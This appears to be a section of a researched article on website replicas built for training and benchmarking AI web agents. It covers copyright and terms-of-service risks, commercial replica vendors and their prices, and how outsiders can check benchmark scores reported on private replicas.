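WebHarbor keeps the real names of the companies whose sites it copies, including United Airlines and Ryanair, and publishes its replicas. *WebHarbor* instructs its coding agent to use real images and brand assets from the live site and to record each file's original web address and digital fingerprint. The suite's images take up about 17 gigabytes.

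These records would help the team find and remove an owner's pictures after a complaint, but they do not replace permission. Even Amazon's consent might not cover a product photograph that belongs to a seller. The WebHarbor team acknowledges that designs, trademarks and images may belong to others, and asks anyone who reuses the material to respect those owners' rights. That would be difficult, because later users would have to work out the rights in thousands of pictures they did not choose.

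Chae and colleagues recommend cloning only sites whose owners have given permission, or using templates made for the purpose. The method they describe for building VeriEnv has no step for asking owners, although VeriEnv covers 149 named websites. It does avoid copying the sites' photographs by using a stock library instead.

Xie and colleagues point out that people may be free to view a page but have no right to copy or redistribute it. They suggest that future releases prioritise WebAnything's construction method, evaluation procedures and anonymised research data, and that how widely each replica is shared should depend on the licences on the original material. This is more cautious than publishing everything, but a second team couldn't reproduce a test from the method alone. It would rebuild the site later, after the original had changed, and its coding agent would write different code,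 so scores on the two copies would not be directly comparable.

### Where the law conflicts with fidelity

The legally safest replica has an invented name, a new design and invented records. These changes mostly make it look less like the original, but they also remove the real photographs and facts that an agent could use on the live site.

Copying how a site works carries less copyright risk than copying how it looks, because copyright doesn't cover methods of operation. A builder can usually reproduce the rule that a room becomes available again after ten minutes without payment, while changing the site's name and colours. That rule may matter more than the logo in a test of whether an agent can complete a booking. Echoverse copies how a kind of application behaves, so its approach has a legal advantage as well as a practical one.

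To learn how a site behaves, a builder may have to fill in forms and make test bookings on the live version, and the site's terms may forbid automated visitors from doing so. Permission would solve this, but a company that wants to keep agents off its site has little reason to help people train them. The Star reports that Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an AI system that aimed to automate shopping on Amazon's site. If Amazon won such a case, an agent that shops perfectly on a replica might still not be allowed to use the original.

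### The companies that sell replicas

AI companies buy replicas mainly for reinforcement learning. Garg told the newspaper that developers want to run thousands of agents at once, and that "if you do that on a real website, you will get blocked". According to The Star, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic use reinforcement learning to build agents, and AI companies pay startups such as AGI and Plato for replicas. Another startup, Matrices, builds replicas for AI training.

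Most of this work is private. Some startups put copies on the public internet to advertise to large AI companies, which also makes the copies easier for the original sites' owners to find. John Qian, the founder of Matrices, said he was not worried about legal action once names and logos had been removed, but acknowledged that the law was not completely settled. Plato's Robert Farlow declined to comment on the legal question.

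Published prices vary widely:

- SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter article, puts the cost at about $20,000 per website. It reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of sites to train and develop ChatGPT Agent. At that price, 200 sites would cost $4 million. The buyer pays once and can reuse the sites for later models.
- The blogger andersonbcdefg, in *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, gives much higher figures for copies of Linear, a tool for managing software projects, and the business software Salesforce. He writes that laboratories regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for them, and sometimes millions.
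- In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. At $20,000 each, that would buy 50,000 websites, so much of the money was presumably meant for other kinds of environment.

The $20,000 price is more than 5,000 times the $3.60 that Chae and colleagues spent per site on VeriEnv, but the two figures cover different things. A commercial price has to cover staff and profit, and the product may include more than the website. On its sales page, *Expert RL Environments Built for Frontier Standards*, the supplier Turing offers "UI Clones" together with task prompts, verifiers and seed data. A buyer may also pay for people to find faults that a coding agent missed. The higher price is not evidence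 that bought replicas match the original sites more closely than research replicas do, because none of these sources compares the two.

These prices could fall as replicas become cheaper to build, so suppliers will probably have to compete on things that are harder to automate, such as reliable verifiers and knowledge of how people use specialised software.

### Checking a score on a private replica

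When a company reports a score on a replica it keeps private, outsiders can't tell whether the tasks were possible or whether the verifier graded them correctly. In the first version of Echoverse's lodging site, for example, 52% of the affected bookings were impossible, and readers know this only because the team published it. Outsiders also can't run a rival agent on a private replica or compare it with the live site.

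Because REAL is publicly available, Kara and colleagues could run their fault tests and judge its grading for themselves without a special arrangement with AGI. But checking a benchmark takes more than access to its websites. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of ten websites, promises a fuller release: the sites, all 1,800 tasks with their starting data and worked solutions, and the complete grading software. The paper adds that results may still vary because models don't always give the same response.

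In *What is REAL Bench?*, AGI, Inc. reports a 99.8% success rate for its own agent, AGI-0, on 1,000 shopping tasks on a REAL replica. The company also built the replica. In April 2025, it had reported 45% for an agent of the same name on REAL's standard tasks. The agent may have improved greatly, but the shopping tasks may also be easier. To find out, an outsider would need the 1,000 tasks and their grading rules as well as the replica.

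Private replicas have one advantage for testing, which is that other developers can't train on tasks nobody outside the company has seen, even by accident. However, private training sites can distort scores on public tests. If a laboratory bought a copy of Airbnb and trained its agent there, the agent's score on REAL's Staynb would partly reflect practice on the same design. An outsider who doesn't know what the laboratory bought can't separate that practice from general skill.

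A complaint about a published replica can change the test. REAL has 112 tasks, about ten per site. Suppose an agent completes 46 of them (41.1%), including two of the ten tasks on one site. If that site's owner forces the replica's removal, the agent's score rises to 44 out of 102 (43.1%), although the agent hasn't changed. Replacing a site's photographs could also affect scores, particularly for agents that work from screenshots. Benchmark maintainers would need to give each altered version a new number and rerun the older agents on it.

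Companies that can't publish a replica could let an independent tester examine it under a confidentiality agreement. The tester could try a sample of tasks by hand, check the verifiers against the stored records and compare the replica's behaviour with the original site's. Companies could also publish the agent's saved actions and the database changes from each trial, which would let others check some of the grading but not try a different agent. Either arrangement would give the public less information than a full release, but more than a percentage score alone.
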